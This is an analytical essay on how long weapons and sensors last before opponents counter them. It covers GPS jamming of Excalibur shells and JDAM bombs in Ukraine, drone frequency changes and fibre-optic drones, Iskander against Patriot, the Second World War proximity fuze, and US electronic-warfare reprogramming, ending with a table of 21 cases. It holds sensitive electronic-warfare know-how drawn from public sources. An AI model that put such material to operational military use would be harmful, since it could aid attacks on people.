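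A weapon that loses GPS can continue on inertial guidance, which estimates position from the weapon's own movements. The American JDAM kit, which turns an unguided bomb into a guided one, can hit within 5 metres of a target with GPS and within 30 metres without it. If half the bombs land within those distances and the scatter is bell-shaped, the share landing within *r* metres is 1 − 0.5^((*r*/*m*)²), where *m* is 5 with GPS and 30 without it. About 94 per cent would then land within 10 metres of the target with GPS, but only 7 per cent without it. Jamming can therefore greatly reduce the hit rate against a small target even if the weapon lands fairly close.

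### Where the Excalibur figures come from

The Kyiv Independent's *The Invisible War* reports that Ukraine received Excalibur shells in March 2022. According to DW, the M777 howitzers that fire them began arriving in April, so Ukrainian gunners probably didn't use the shells before then.

The claim that its hit rate fell from 70 to 6 per cent in six weeks appears in testimony to the US Congress in March 2024. Patt (2024), in *Too Critical to Fail*, attributed it to Jack Watling of RUSI in a footnote but named no document. Watling's own paper with Sylvia, published ten months later, gives the same percentages but dates the 6 per cent figure to August 2023. They attribute most of the early misses to gunners receiving the wrong coordinates.

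The other pair of figures comes from confidential Ukrainian assessments. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that more than 50 per cent of Excalibur shells hit their targets early in 2023, and that the rate fell below 10 per cent over the following months. Gall and Golovin's *Russia Counters Some U.S. Weapons in Ukraine* (The New York Times, 2024) describes the same decline, drawing on two unpublished reports that may include the assessments the Post obtained. The data, summarised in Online.ua's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine*, cover nearly 3,000 shells fired between December 2022 and August 2023.

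| Date | Share of shells hitting | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| First use, 2022 | 70% | Watling and Sylvia |
| January 2023 | 55% | Unpublished study, via Online.ua |
| July 2023 | 7% | Unpublished study, via Online.ua |
| August 2023 | 6% | Unpublished study; also Watling and Sylvia |

All these figures except the six weeks fit a single decline over time. If the rate had dropped to 6 per cent six weeks after first use, gunners could hardly have been hitting with 55 per cent of their shells the following January. The six weeks may cover only the steepest part of the decline. *Electronic warfare* reports that shells suddenly began to fail in March 2023 and that weeks passed without a successful hit. A unit facing newly arrived jammers could have lost most of its accuracy within six weeks, but Patt gives no evidence for this.

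The exact size of the fall is uncertain. The Ukrainian assessments warned that gunners fired far fewer shells late in the study and that many of those landed unobserved. Online.ua also reports that the cost of each successful hit rose about sixfold, from $300,000 to $1.9 million, while the hit rate fell ninefold. At the worst point, one shell in 19 hit, which implies a price of $100,000 a shell. At that price, the January cost implies that one shell in three hit, well below 55 per cent. The cost figures may include unobserved shells that the hit rates leave out. But even a fall from one in three to one in 19 is a drop of 84 per cent.

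The cause is not completely settled either. The Ukrainian assessments blamed GPS jamming, while *Electronic warfare* considered it more likely that jammers were disrupting the radar fuze, which determines when the shell explodes. The Washington Post adds that guided shells from other Western countries also became less effective. Some of these did not use GPS, so GPS jamming cannot explain their decline, and the Russians may have had more than one effective countermeasure.

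The best estimate is that Russia defeated Excalibur between March and July 2023, up to 11 to 15 months after its first use in Ukraine. There is no good evidence that the problem was fixed. *Electronic warfare*, dated 3 July by RUSI's *The latest in the battle of jamming with electronic beams* (2023), quotes a Western official as saying the shell was hitting its targets again, but the study's two lowest monthly rates are for July and August. Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that the United States stopped supplying Excalibur around November. Most gunners had already stopped using it, partly because each shot required time-consuming calculations and programming.

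### What Russia had in place

McCrory writes in *Electronic Warfare in Ukraine* that Russia has invested heavily in electronic warfare since its 2008 military reforms, in response to NATO's dependence on sophisticated electronics. *The Underwhelming Performance Of Russian Land Forces Electronic Warfare* estimates that all the Russian army's independent electronic warfare brigades and 28 of its 32 tactical companies deployed for the invasion. Watling found that Ukraine lost 90 per cent of the drones it flew before July 2022, mainly to electronic warfare.

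At first, Russian forces could not use all this equipment freely. *Electronic warfare* reports that they reduced their ground-based jamming two days into the invasion because it was disrupting their own communications. Large jammers also reveal their position when they transmit, and Russia had to pull many of its best ones further back.

A static front made jamming easier. The Kyiv Independent, citing RUSI, reports that Russia placed one large electronic warfare system along every 10 kilometres of the line. Online.ua adds that Russia set up jammers around headquarters and command centres. If each large system could jam GPS out to 30 kilometres, a shell over the front would be within range of six or seven at once, from different directions.

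Russia therefore had the equipment and technical understanding before Excalibur arrived. It probably spent most of the year putting enough jammers in the right places and learning to run them without disrupting its own units.

### JDAM, rockets and a bomb that kept working

Experience with JDAM-ER, a longer-range version of the JDAM kit, also supports this explanation. Ukraine began using it in February 2023. The Washington Post reports that its success rate dropped within weeks, with bombs missing by 65 feet to three-quarters of a mile. The Kyiv Independent dates the trouble with JDAM to April, along with similar trouble for GMLRS, the guided rocket that HIMARS launchers fire.

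Excalibur had been in Ukraine for about a year by then and JDAM for only weeks, yet both began to fail in the same spring. A dense network of jammers probably came into use along the front at about that time and affected everything that relied on GPS. If Russian specialists had instead needed a year to learn to counter each weapon, JDAM should have lasted into 2024. American forces had used JDAM since 1999, but never against an opponent with Russia's ability to jam GPS.

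JDAM's makers did repair it, by making sure that each bomb had a good GPS signal before it left the aircraft. Leaked American documents from that spring, cited in *Electronic warfare*, suggested that jamming had caused four of nine Ukrainian air strikes with the bomb to miss. Improved systems arrived in May. Russian forces then increased their jamming, and hit rates reached their lowest point in July, but the rate was above 60 per cent for much of the year. The repair was probably possible because the aircraft could carry the bomb to where reception was good, whereas an artillery shell has to find the satellites after leaving the gun.

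| Weapon | First use in Ukraine | Effective countermeasure | Time to defeat | Owner's repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excalibur | 2022, April at the earliest | March–July 2023 | Up to 11–15 months | None known |
| JDAM-ER | February 2023 | By April 2023 | Weeks | May 2023; partly countered again by July |
| GMLRS | 2022 | From April 2023 | Up to about a year | Extra positioning equipment, effect unknown |

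The GMLRS hit rate fell more slowly. Euromaidan Press' *Only 10% of Ukraine’s deep strikes hit their targets* (2025) gives hit rates of 70 per cent in 2022, 30 per cent in 2023–24 and about 8 per cent in 2025, which it attributes to RUSI data. Russian air defences also improved, so jamming may not account for the whole drop. In 2024 one senior Ukrainian officer told The Washington Post that HIMARS had become "completely ineffective", but the military still rated the rockets as effective. Jamming could make them miss by 50 feet or more, which is enough to miss a pontoon bridge but matters little against a large depot.

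Ukraine received the GBU-39, a small American bomb, in November 2023. Nearly 90 per cent of those dropped from aircraft hit their targets. Ukrainian assessments attributed this to the bomb's small size, which makes it harder to detect and intercept, but size does not explain how its guidance survived jamming. A ground-launched version did badly in Ukraine, so the launch method evidently mattered too.

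### Drones and their radio links

The operator of a radio-controlled drone sends commands and receives video by radio. A jammer near the target has a large advantage because the drone gets closer to it as it attacks. When the drone is 100 metres from the jammer and 10 kilometres from its operator, the jammer's signal is 10,000 times stronger at the drone than the operator's, if both transmit at equal power. Even a small jammer can therefore protect a vehicle or a trench.

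*Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, traces how the two sides reacted to each other. In spring 2022 Ukrainian units used commercial quadcopters to find Russian columns, and Russia responded with truck-mounted jammers. By autumn the Ukrainians had added signal amplifiers and remote antennas. First-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot wearing video goggles flies directly into the target, appeared early in 2023. During that year jammers shrank from truck-mounted systems to devices weighing 1 to 30 kilograms, and listening units identified the drones' frequencies so that jammers could target them.

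Operators responded by changing frequency. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army, draws on interviews with 38 Ukrainian and Australian soldiers, engineers and specialists. In 2023 most FPV drones worked around 868 or 915 megahertz. Between 2024 and 2025 the range widened, starting at 300–400 megahertz and reaching 1,200 megahertz.

This forces a jammer to spread its power more thinly. If it once covered 30 megahertz in total and now has to cover 900, it has one-thirtieth of the power at each frequency, so its reach falls to less than a fifth of what it was (one divided by the square root of 30). Its owner can buy more jammers, but Molloy reports that those along the front still do not cover the full range of frequencies. Drone operators have also replaced analogue video, which anyone with a receiver on the right frequency could watch, with digital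 links that hop between frequencies.

A manufacturer that stops following these changes soon sells useless equipment. The director of Kvertus, a Ukrainian jammer company, told The Kyiv Independent that some foreign products still targeted frequencies nobody had used in the war for two or three years. The director had an interest in saying so, but Molloy's account of the frequency changes makes the claim plausible.

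### Fibre-optic control

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a hair-thin glass cable that carries commands and video, so it has no radio link to jam or detect. Drones that recognise targets themselves can also avoid jamming, but fibre lets a human pilot keep control inside buildings and tunnels, where radio fails.

Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as Flash, first documented Russian drones of this kind on 7 March 2024. Molloy writes that Ukrainians reproduced the technique a week later. They could respond this quickly because they already knew how to do it. An engineer told Molloy that their company had built a fibre-optic drone in 2022, when 500 metres of cable cost $1,000. At that price, a 10-kilometre spool would have cost $20,000.

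Production took much longer. Kostiuk and colleagues report that Ukraine struggled to make fibre-optic drones in large numbers and that Russia increased its output from November 2024, eight months after Beskrestnov's report. Molloy's engineer dates large-scale production of the fibre to 2024–25. By mid-2026, according to the Strategic Studies Institute's *Ukraine's War Effort in Mid-2026*, Ukrainian companies were making the drones more cheaply and had doubled or tripled their range. The usual range was 15 to 25 kilometres in January 2026. Molloy cites later reports of 40 to 50 kilometres and of Russian efforts to reach 65 kilometres.

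Nobody had found a way to jam the fibre-optic link by June 2026, 27 months after the first documented use. Soldiers shoot the drones down with shotguns or try to intercept them physically, but there are no published loss rates to show how well this works. The cable spool adds weight, and in the woods of Russia's Kursk region pilots had to fly slowly to avoid snagging the fibre on trees, which made the drones easier to shoot.

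Radio-controlled drones remain in wide use, and one of Molloy's interviewees insisted that they had not lost their relevance. Kostiuk and colleagues write that fibre-optic control has partially neutralised jamming equipment, which is more accurate than the claim in their summary that it made the electronic warfare race obsolete.

### Two weeks or three months?

Patt testified that a new weapon performs at its best for about two weeks before countermeasures emerge, and that a radio lasts about three months before someone has to reprogram or replace it. The same footnote credits Watling for both figures, again without naming a document. Writers often say that drones and the defences against them go through a full cycle of adaptation in two weeks to three months, but in Patt's testimony the two numbers describe different things.

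A winter 2025–26 article from CEPA, a Washington think tank, gives the same range, citing Samuel Bendett of the research organisation CNA. Bendett had concluded the previous summer that both sides developed new drones and defences on a cycle of two weeks to three months. The article does not explain how he arrived at this, so his estimate may not be independent of Patt's. The war correspondent David Kirichenko told CEPA that the cycle typically took a few months but sometimes shrank to a few weeks, for instance when Russians experimented with frequencies.

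| Estimate | Given by | What it counts | How well documented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | Patt | Time until countermeasures to a new weapon appear | Credited to Watling, no document |
| 3 months | Patt | Life of a radio before reprogramming or replacement | Credited to Watling, no document |
| 2 weeks to 3 months | Bendett, via CEPA | Development of new drones and defences | Expert judgement, method not given |
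| A few weeks to a few months | Kirichenko, via CEPA | Adaptation and countermeasure; frequency changes at the fast end | Correspondent's judgement, with an example |
| 4–6 weeks | Molloy | A major modification to a long-range drone | Interview study, no individual cases timed |

None of these estimates measures time to defeat. Molloy's estimate of four to six weeks is the most recent and has the clearest definition, but it covers only development and applies to long-range drones, which Molloy says change more slowly than FPV drones.

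Cases with known dates suggest that widespread use takes longer. The change from two main frequency bands to a much wider range took at least a year. A Ukrainian copy of a Russian drone controlled by fibre-optic cable appeared within a week of the original being documented, but large-scale Russian production began only after eight months.

According to CEPA, Russian armoured vehicles began advancing in October 2025 under thick fog, which blinded the daylight cameras on most Ukrainian drones. The Ukrainians fitted a significant share of their drones with thermal cameras, which detect heat through fog. Russian gains peaked at about 27 square miles a day on 1–2 December and fell to four a day by the end of the year. If thermal cameras caused the fall, Ukraine took roughly two to three months to introduce a known device widely enough to slow the advance. Russian losses were also very heavy that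 December, so the cameras may explain only part of the fall.

Changing a frequency or software can take days or weeks, and a new device can take a month or more. Getting either to enough units usually takes several months, and sometimes over a year. The two-week figure is plausible for a first attempt at a countermeasure, but far too short for defeating a weapon.

### Iskander against Patriot

In autumn 2025 several reports claimed that Russia had changed the software of its Iskander-M ballistic missile so that it manoeuvred more near the end of its flight. Patriot, the American system that defends some Ukrainian cities, aims its interceptors at where it predicts a missile will be, and a late turn makes that prediction wrong.

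RUSI's *Iskander*, by Sam Cranny-Evans and Sidharth Kaushal, tests these reports against a dataset that the Ukrainian researcher Petro Ivaniuk compiled. It covers Iskanders and Kinzhals, a related air-launched missile.

| Period | Missiles fired | Intercepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022–24 October 2025, including Kinzhals | 939 | 227 | 24% |
| Start of 2025 to the summer | 128 | 20 | 16% |
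| June–September 2025 | 179 | 67 | 37% |
| 1–24 October 2025 | 78 | 14 | 18% |

(The middle two rows include North Korean KN-23 missiles.) The rate halved between the summer and October, but October's rate was slightly higher than the rate for the first part of the year, so the summer was unusual. Much of the summer's success came from two attacks. Ukraine shot down all eight missiles in one and 17 of 27 in the other. Without those two attacks, the summer rate would be 29 per cent.

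The drop from 37 to 18 per cent would be very unlikely to occur by chance if each missile's outcome were independent, but missiles in the same attack face the same defenders, who usually stop most of them or none. The summer's 179 missiles came in only 50 attacks, and Ukraine intercepted nothing in 36 of those. A few attacks on well-defended or undefended places can therefore change the monthly rate substantially.

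The full dataset shows the same pattern. Ukraine intercepted no Iskanders or Kinzhals in 273 of 345 attacks, and all or most in only 18, about 5 per cent. RUSI counts 593 missiles that got through, but subtracting the 227 intercepted from the 939 fired leaves 712. The 593 figure probably covers only the attacks in which Ukraine intercepted nothing. If so, the other 72 attacks involved 346 missiles, and Ukraine shot down about two-thirds of them.

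Ukraine had only six Patriot batteries, so many missiles that got through never came within range of one. Evidence from places that had Patriot, such as Kyiv and Odesa, is more relevant. RUSI finds a decline there too, but dates it to around 2024, when the rate fell to 15 per cent over the year, so a software change in 2025 could not have caused it.

Russia may still have changed how the missile flies. On a steeper path, an Iskander spends less time in dense air and arrives faster. The sideways force it can produce grows with the square of its speed, so a missile arriving 20 per cent faster could turn with 44 per cent more force. It would fly the same curve in less time, leaving the defenders less time to react. A steeper path shortens the missile's range, but Russia had recently been aiming many Iskanders at training sites within 150 to 200 kilometres of territory it controlled.

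The main objection is that PAC-3, the more advanced Patriot interceptor, has succeeded in tests against targets much faster than an Iskander. Ukraine's older GEM-T interceptors may cope less well with sharp turns. Late manoeuvring was also not new, since a Russian engineering association described it in 2019.

Better decoys would also fit the reports of new software. The Iskander can release six decoys, and an update might help them deceive PAC-3's radar, but RUSI found no concrete evidence of this. RUSI considers larger salvos an unlikely explanation because Ukraine seems to intercept a higher share of missiles when Russia fires more of them together.

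Results from just after the dataset ends were equally uneven. Ukraine intercepted four of nine Iskanders on 25 October and none of nine ballistic missiles, including Kinzhals, on 29 October. In a report covering the air war to early 2026, the Snake Island Institute still describes Patriot as the only system consistently effective against ballistic missiles.

It is therefore plausible that Russia improved the Iskander in 2025, but the interception rates do not show that it defeated Patriot. A better test would compare how many interceptors Patriot crews fired per missile destroyed before and after the change, but Ukraine has not published those numbers.

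## Holding back, varying and reprogramming

Russia may have rewritten the Iskander's software to keep the missile effective against Patriot. Militaries have tried to keep other systems from being countered as quickly by hiding a weapon or one of its settings, making its behaviour less predictable, or updating it soon after the enemy changes something. Hiding a weapon means using it less, and making it less predictable means it will sometimes respond wrongly. Updates require a large organisation that notices the enemy's change.

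### A fuze that stayed at sea

Gunners had to set an ordinary anti-aircraft shell to explode after a fixed time, so they had to predict when it would reach the aircraft. The American proximity fuze removed the need for this prediction by using a small radio in the nose of the shell. According to *APL and the VT Fuze*, a history by Johns Hopkins APL, which developed the fuze, the radio transmitted continuously and received the waves reflected by a target. The outgoing and returning waves combined to produce a ripple that grew stronger as the shell got closer. At about 70 feet, the ripple was strong enough to trip an electronic switch and explode the shell.

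The ripple came from the Doppler effect, which German engineers also used to tell aircraft from chaff. At 200 megahertz, a shell closing at 600 metres a second would produce a ripple of 800 hertz. An opponent who knew this could transmit a radio wave that rippled at about the same rate, and the shell would explode far from its target.

The Combined Chiefs of Staff, who directed British and American strategy, banned the fuze wherever the enemy might recover a dud. Allen, writing for the Warfare History Network, traces the ban to American air force generals, who feared that the enemy would use the fuze against Allied aircraft. Ships could use it because their duds sank. The first shells went to three American ships in the South Pacific, and on 5 January 1943 the fuze brought down its first Japanese aircraft. The Navy waited about six months longer to use it in the Atlantic and Mediterranean,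 partly because Germany was more likely than Japan to have receivers that could pick up its signals.

In 1944 gunners also used the fuze against V-1 flying bombs aimed at England, where the Germans could not collect the duds. Price (1985), in *The Evolution of Electronic Warfare Equipment and Techniques in the USA*, reports that gunners needed an average of 156 shells to bring down one V-1, compared with about 2,800 using older fuzes. The fuze may not account for the whole improvement, because gunners also received better radar and aiming equipment that summer.

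According to *Shells hunt targets by radio*, for almost two years the Allies kept the proximity fuze away from places where the enemy could recover duds. They lifted the ban in December 1944, during the Battle of the Bulge. Until then, their armies had gone without a fuze that could burst artillery shells at the best height above enemy troops.

The ban made less difference to the armies in 1943 than one might assume from its dates, because there were few fuzes to spare. By December 1943 manufacturers had made 1,164,000 for the US Navy and only 126,000 for the Army. But the American chiefs of staff had given the navies priority partly to keep the fuze out of enemy hands, so the same policy helped cause the Army's shortage.

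### The jammer Germany never built

During the Ardennes offensive, the Germans overran an American ammunition dump that held the new proximity-fuzed shells. In *Proximity Fuze Jamming*, the American engineer Winfield Salisbury writes that the dump held 20,000 of them. He says the Germans never realised what they had captured because their engineers thought such a fuze could not survive the forces inside a gun. *Shells hunt targets by radio* adds that the Americans recovered the dump intact.

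The US Army Air Forces could not count on that and asked urgently for a jammer. Engineers at Wright Field in Ohio had never heard of the fuze, but Price reports that they built a jammer within two weeks. The shell's body served as the fuze's aerial, which limited the fuze to frequencies between about 180 and 220 megahertz. An existing jammer covered that band, and the engineers added a motor that swept the jamming up and down the band.

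Over about three months in Florida, gunners fired some 1,600 live shells, one at a time, towards a B-17 bomber carrying the jammer. They aimed slightly to one side, so that at 20,000 feet a shell unaffected by the jamming would explode at least 240 feet away. The trials showed that jamming could make the fuze significantly less effective.

Salisbury had reached the same result earlier in the war. Merle Tuve, who led the fuze's development, was telling the armed forces that nobody could interfere with it. Two senior scientists, Vannevar Bush and Alfred Loomis, doubted this and asked Salisbury to try. Test shells falling back to earth normally burst 30 to 40 feet above the ground, but jamming made them burst at about 4,000 feet. Tuve blamed a faulty batch, even after more shells burst at the normal height with the jammer off. Yet he had included jamming among the tasks on an organisation chart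 he sketched in April 1942, which Hyatt reproduces.

Bush and Loomis kept Salisbury's result from the armed forces, in case they refused to use the fuze. This may explain why the Wright Field engineers heard that earlier tests had shown the fuze to be immune, and had to start again. (Salisbury recalls a rush to build 200 of the original jammers after the Ardennes, whereas Price's witnesses describe a different one.)

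No German or Japanese countermeasure to the proximity fuze is known from the 31 months between its first success and the end of the war. Secrecy probably contributed, since a well-equipped laboratory that knew what the fuze was could build a jammer in two weeks. But Germany failed to recognise thousands of working fuzes in 1944, so it might not have recognised a dud in 1943 either. The British had less to protect when they withheld chaff, because Germany had already invented it.

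### Modes saved for war

An owner can also put a system into service but keep one of its settings hidden. The US armed forces call such settings wartime reserve modes, a term listed in *JP 3-13.1*, their joint doctrine on electronic warfare. For example, a radar's crew might train on one group of frequencies and save another for war, so that enemy signals intelligence has no chance to record the second group beforehand.

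North Vietnamese crews achieved a similar surprise in November 1967, when some Fan Song radars moved to a frequency below the band that American jamming pods covered. Whether or not the crews had deliberately held that frequency in reserve, their advantage began to disappear once the Americans retuned the pods. An enemy can also discover a reserve mode before it is used by capturing the equipment. British scientists learned from the parts taken at Bruneval how far a Würzburg could retune, regardless of which frequencies its crews had been using.

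The main weakness of a reserve mode is that crews get little practice with it. Suppose they succeed in 50 per cent of engagements with the familiar mode and would succeed in only 35 per cent with the reserve mode. Switching helps only after enemy countermeasures have pushed the familiar mode's success rate below 35 per cent. If regular practice would have raised the reserve mode's rate to 50 per cent, keeping it secret means 15 fewer successes in every 100 engagements fought with it until the crews have caught up.

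Air & Space Forces Magazine's *JSE* reports that pilots of the American F-35 fighter cannot use some of the aircraft's functions and tactics on training ranges, because doing so could reveal them to potential adversaries. They practise in a simulator called the Joint Simulation Environment instead. According to the U.S. Navy, groups training there fly more sorties in a week than in a year on open-air ranges.

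The simulator gives pilots much of the practice they would otherwise lose, but its simulated enemy missiles and radars are based on intelligence models. If a model is wrong, as American assumptions about Soviet flares were, pilots can practise for years without finding out.

### Finding a threshold in four tests

An opponent who can provoke a system and watch the result may find a hidden setting quickly. Suppose a sensor reacts to any signal at or above its threshold, and the threshold is one of *M* possible levels. Each test at the middle of the remaining levels rules out about half of them, whether or not the sensor reacts, so the opponent needs about log₂ *M* tests.

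With 16 possible levels and a threshold of 11, the search goes like this.

| Test | Signal level | Does the sensor react? | Thresholds still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | No | 9–16 |
| 2 | 12 | Yes | 9–12 |
| 3 | 10 | No | 11–12 |
| 4 | 11 | Yes | 11 |

No method can guarantee finding a setting in three yes-or-no tests if there are more than eight possibilities, because three results can distinguish only eight. Adding settings doesn't help the owner much. Finding which of 1,024 possible thresholds a sensor uses takes ten tests, and doubling the number to 2,048 adds only one.

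The search works only if the opponent can control the signal, see the reaction and survive it, and if the results also apply to the next device. Sweepers learn one result from a mine that explodes, but they need another mine with the same threshold to continue the search. Minelayers can therefore make the search harder by varying the settings.

### When the response is random

A sensor that responds with some randomness forces the opponent to repeat each test. Suppose the same sensor responds wrongly 20 per cent of the time, either missing a signal that is strong enough or reacting to one that is too weak. Four tests, each run once, would now find the threshold only 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴).

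The opponent can repeat each test and accept the majority result. If it runs each test 11 times, the majority is wrong about 1.2 per cent of the time, so it gets all four steps right about 95 per cent of the time. That takes 44 tests instead of four.

| Share of responses that are wrong | Repeats of each test | Total tests for at least a 95% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 |
| 10% | 5 | 20 |
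| 20% | 11 | 44 |
| 30% | 29 | 116 |

An opponent with a more efficient method could succeed with fewer tests, though still many more than four. But the sensor makes the same mistakes against real targets. At a 20 per cent error rate, it misses one target in five and reacts to one harmless object in five, which would be unacceptable in a weapon that might fire on its own side. At 50 per cent, the opponent learns nothing from testing the sensor, but the sensor is also useless.

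Choosing responses at random reduces effectiveness much less when the owner has several good options. Suppose one response works 60 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent. Using the second in a quarter of engagements lowers the average only to 57.5 per cent. If the second works 10 per cent of the time, the average falls to 47.5 per cent. A radar with many equally good frequencies can therefore switch among them at random with almost no loss of performance.

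Randomness also causes trouble when friendly units need to predict what a system will do. It makes faults harder to find too, because the owner's testers, like the opponent, have to repeat their trials.

### From a strange signal to a loaded aircraft

Reprogramming lets an owner change a rule after the system has entered service. A military aircraft's warning receiver identifies a radar by comparing its signal with stored data, and stored instructions determine how the aircraft's jammers and decoys respond. The US Air Force keeps this information in mission data files, which have been called "the brains of the airplane" (DefenseScoop, 2025). If an enemy radar starts using a new pulse pattern, the receiver may not recognise it or may mistake it for something else.

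The Department of the Air Force's *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2026), a 2021 manual with a recent supplement for one fighter wing, sets out how units should respond. The process starts when analysts or their software detect that an intercepted signal differs from those on record, or when an aircrew reports that its equipment did not work properly. Intelligence specialists assess whether the signal is a real capability of the enemy system, but the reprogramming centres can start work without waiting for that assessment.

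Engineers then test how the aircraft's equipment handles the signal. They may find that no change is necessary, that new tactics will be enough, or that the aircraft needs different hardware. They send units a warning with interim tactics. If new data will solve the problem, they write it, test it in the laboratory and, if necessary, in flight, and distribute it over a classified network. A higher headquarters authorises the change, the wing's commanders approve it, and maintenance crews load the data.

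| Priority | Normal use | Target time | What the target covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Combat | 24 hours | From confirming that a change is needed to releasing it |
| Urgent | Crisis | 72 hours | From confirmation to delivery to flying units; negotiable for complex changes |
| Routine | Day-to-day operations | 120 days at the 51st Fighter Wing in South Korea | From notice of the change to loading all affected aircraft and equipment |

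These figures are goals, and they leave out the time needed to intercept the signal and recognise that it matters. The specialists Vedula and colleagues interviewed thought this could take years in the worst case. The emergency target also excludes the time needed to load the update onto aircraft.

In an emergency, centres save time by sending out new data before testing whether it works with the ground equipment that crews use to load and inspect their systems. Crews may therefore see false fault warnings. The centres also stop all their other work.

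### Goals and results

The Air Force has talked about much shorter times. DefenseScoop (2024) reports that former commanders of the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, which oversees this work, described a "moonshot" of sending out updates for priority threats within three hours. Colonel Larry Fenner, the commander at the time, wanted to go even faster, perhaps by using machine learning to help bring in data from units near the enemy. But in December 2024 Fenner was still looking for tools to automate the work and was "not sold yet" on what industry was offering, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*. Air Combat Command likewise describes meeting wartime timelines as the purpose of its Agile Integrated Reprogramming process.

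There is some evidence that reprogramming has become faster. In Breaking Defense's *As EW proliferates, Air Force Spectrum Warfare Wing speeds organic waveform development* (2025), Fenner reports that the wing has halved the time it takes to reprogram waveforms in some cases. Waveforms are the signals a jammer transmits, so the improvement covers only part of the process. Fenner did not give the original time, so the amount of time saved is unknown. The article says that updates took weeks to months during the Cold War, when a recorded signal had to go to a laboratory and the solution had to come back, and that they now need to take days or even hours.

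The most ambitious proposals for adaptive electronic warfare would avoid that journey by having equipment on the aircraft work out its own response to an unfamiliar signal. Fenner's claim is about people developing and testing waveforms faster, so it is not evidence that equipment can work out its own responses in combat. In March 2026, the manual's targets were still 24 and 72 hours. The 51st Fighter Wing's routine standard of 120 days is longer than the three months that, according to Patt, a radio in Ukraine lasts before it needs reprogramming or replacing.

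### What new software cannot fix

Reprogramming helps only if the hardware can detect the new signal and produce the right response. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How Electronic Countermeasures Went Wrong* (1989) describes how this limit affected the American B-1B bomber. Engineers designed its basic receiver between 1974 and 1978 but never fully developed it. From 1981 the Air Force added a new computer, software and jamming techniques, but the system never met its goals. Brigadier General Noah Loy, who oversaw the purchase of such equipment, explained that software could not make up for the limits of the old design.

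American planners had also designed jammers for equipment they expected the Soviet Union to build. They assumed that Soviet radars would switch from analogue to digital signal processing, as American ones had, and planned to disrupt the digital processors. Soviet designers mostly kept analogue processors, which resisted the new jamming techniques. American industry could not easily build realistic copies for testing because it had given up analogue development long before.

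Hyatt describes a longer-lasting solution for American naval missiles. Early missiles found a target's direction by rotating the receiving beam and measuring how the signal's strength changed. An enemy could mislead them by varying the strength of a jamming signal. Designers added a separate fix for each kind of jamming, but many caused new problems.

In the 1960s the Talos missile's designers adopted monopulse guidance, which compares the signals from several beams at the same instant, so changes in the jammer's strength over time no longer disturb the measurement. In laboratory tests and live firings, the missile came closer to targets that were jamming than to those that were not, because the jammer acted as a beacon. Hyatt was describing the laboratory's own work, and the results apply only to jammers carried by the target itself. Researchers had already worked out the principle in the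 1940s, but one early receiver needed 98 vacuum tubes, and the Navy had to wait for solid-state electronics to fit the system inside the missile.

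## What set the time to defeat

Opponents defeated some of the systems described so far within weeks and never defeated others. The difference comes partly from what they already knew, what they captured and how much they had to build, and partly just from the date chosen as the start of the count.

### Twenty-one cases side by side

The table lists the defeated systems from shortest to longest time to defeat, using the middle of the range where the dates are uncertain. Styx and the SA-6 come next because the record gives only an upper limit for each one's time to defeat. The last four systems had no effective countermeasure when their war ended or, for the fibre-optic drone, by June 2026. "Before use" means the opponent understood the system, at least in outline, before the first use listed. A dash means there is no date or interval to give.

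| System | First use | Explained | Effective countermeasure | Time to defeat | Owner's repair | Exploitation window | Slowest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y-Gerät | Early 1941 | Before use | Early 1941 | About zero | None known | – | None after first use |
| JDAM-ER | Feb 2023 | Before use | By Apr 2023 | Up to 2 months | May 2023, partial | About 1 month | Distribution |
| Knickebein | Late Aug 1940 (heavy use) | Before use | Aug–Nov 1940 | Up to 3 months | None | To end of use | Distribution |
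| Zaunkönig torpedo | Sept 1943 | Before use | Sept–Dec 1943 | Up to 3 months | Ready in 1945, unused | Over 16 months | Distribution |
| German acoustic mine | Oct 1940 | Oct 1940 | By end of Dec 1940 | 2–3 months | 1941, partial | Up to 1 year | Distribution |
| SA-7 in Vietnam | Apr 1972 | Before use | Summer 1972 | 2–4 months | Flare filter only | – | Distribution |
| German magnetic mine | Sept–Oct 1939 | Nov 1939 | Mar–Apr 1940 | 5–8 months | May 1940, partial | 1–2 months, or 5 years | Building and distribution |
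| Fritz X and Hs 293 | July–Aug 1943 | Nov 1943 | Jan–Apr 1944 | 5–9 months | None | To end of use | Unclear |
| SN-2 | Autumn 1943 | July 1944 | Late July 1944 | 9–10 months | None known | – | Explaining |
| X-Gerät | By Sept 1940 | After mid-Nov 1940 | Jan 1941 or spring 1942 | 4–20 months | Early 1941, partial | – | Unclear |
| ASV Mark III | Feb–Mar 1943 | By Sept 1943 | Feb–Apr 1944 | 11–14 months | Replaced from early 1944 | About zero | Unclear |
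| Excalibur | Apr 2022 or later | Before use | Mar–July 2023 | Up to 11–15 months | None known | – | Distribution |
| ASV Mark II | Early 1941 | Spring 1942 | Aug–Sept 1942 | About 18 months | Replaced Feb–Mar 1943 | 5–7 months | Explaining |
| SA-2 over Vietnam | July 1965 | Largely before use | Jan 1967 | About 18 months | Nov 1967, partial | 10 months or more | Building |
| Würzburg | 1940 | By spring 1942 | July 1943 | About 3 years | Aug 1943 | About 1 month | Unclear |
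| Styx against Israel | Oct 1967 | – | By Oct 1973 | At most 6 years | None in that war | – | Unknown |
| SA-6 against Israel | Oct 1973 | – | By June 1982 | At most 8 years 8 months | None in 1982 | – | Unknown |
| American pressure mine | May 1945 | By July 1945 | None | Over 2 months | – | – | Building |
| German pressure mine | June 1944 | Before use | None | Over 11 months | – | – | Building |
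| Fibre-optic drone | Mar 2024 | Before use | None | Over 27 months | – | – | Building |
| Proximity fuze | Jan 1943 | Never | None | Over 31 months | – | – | Noticing |

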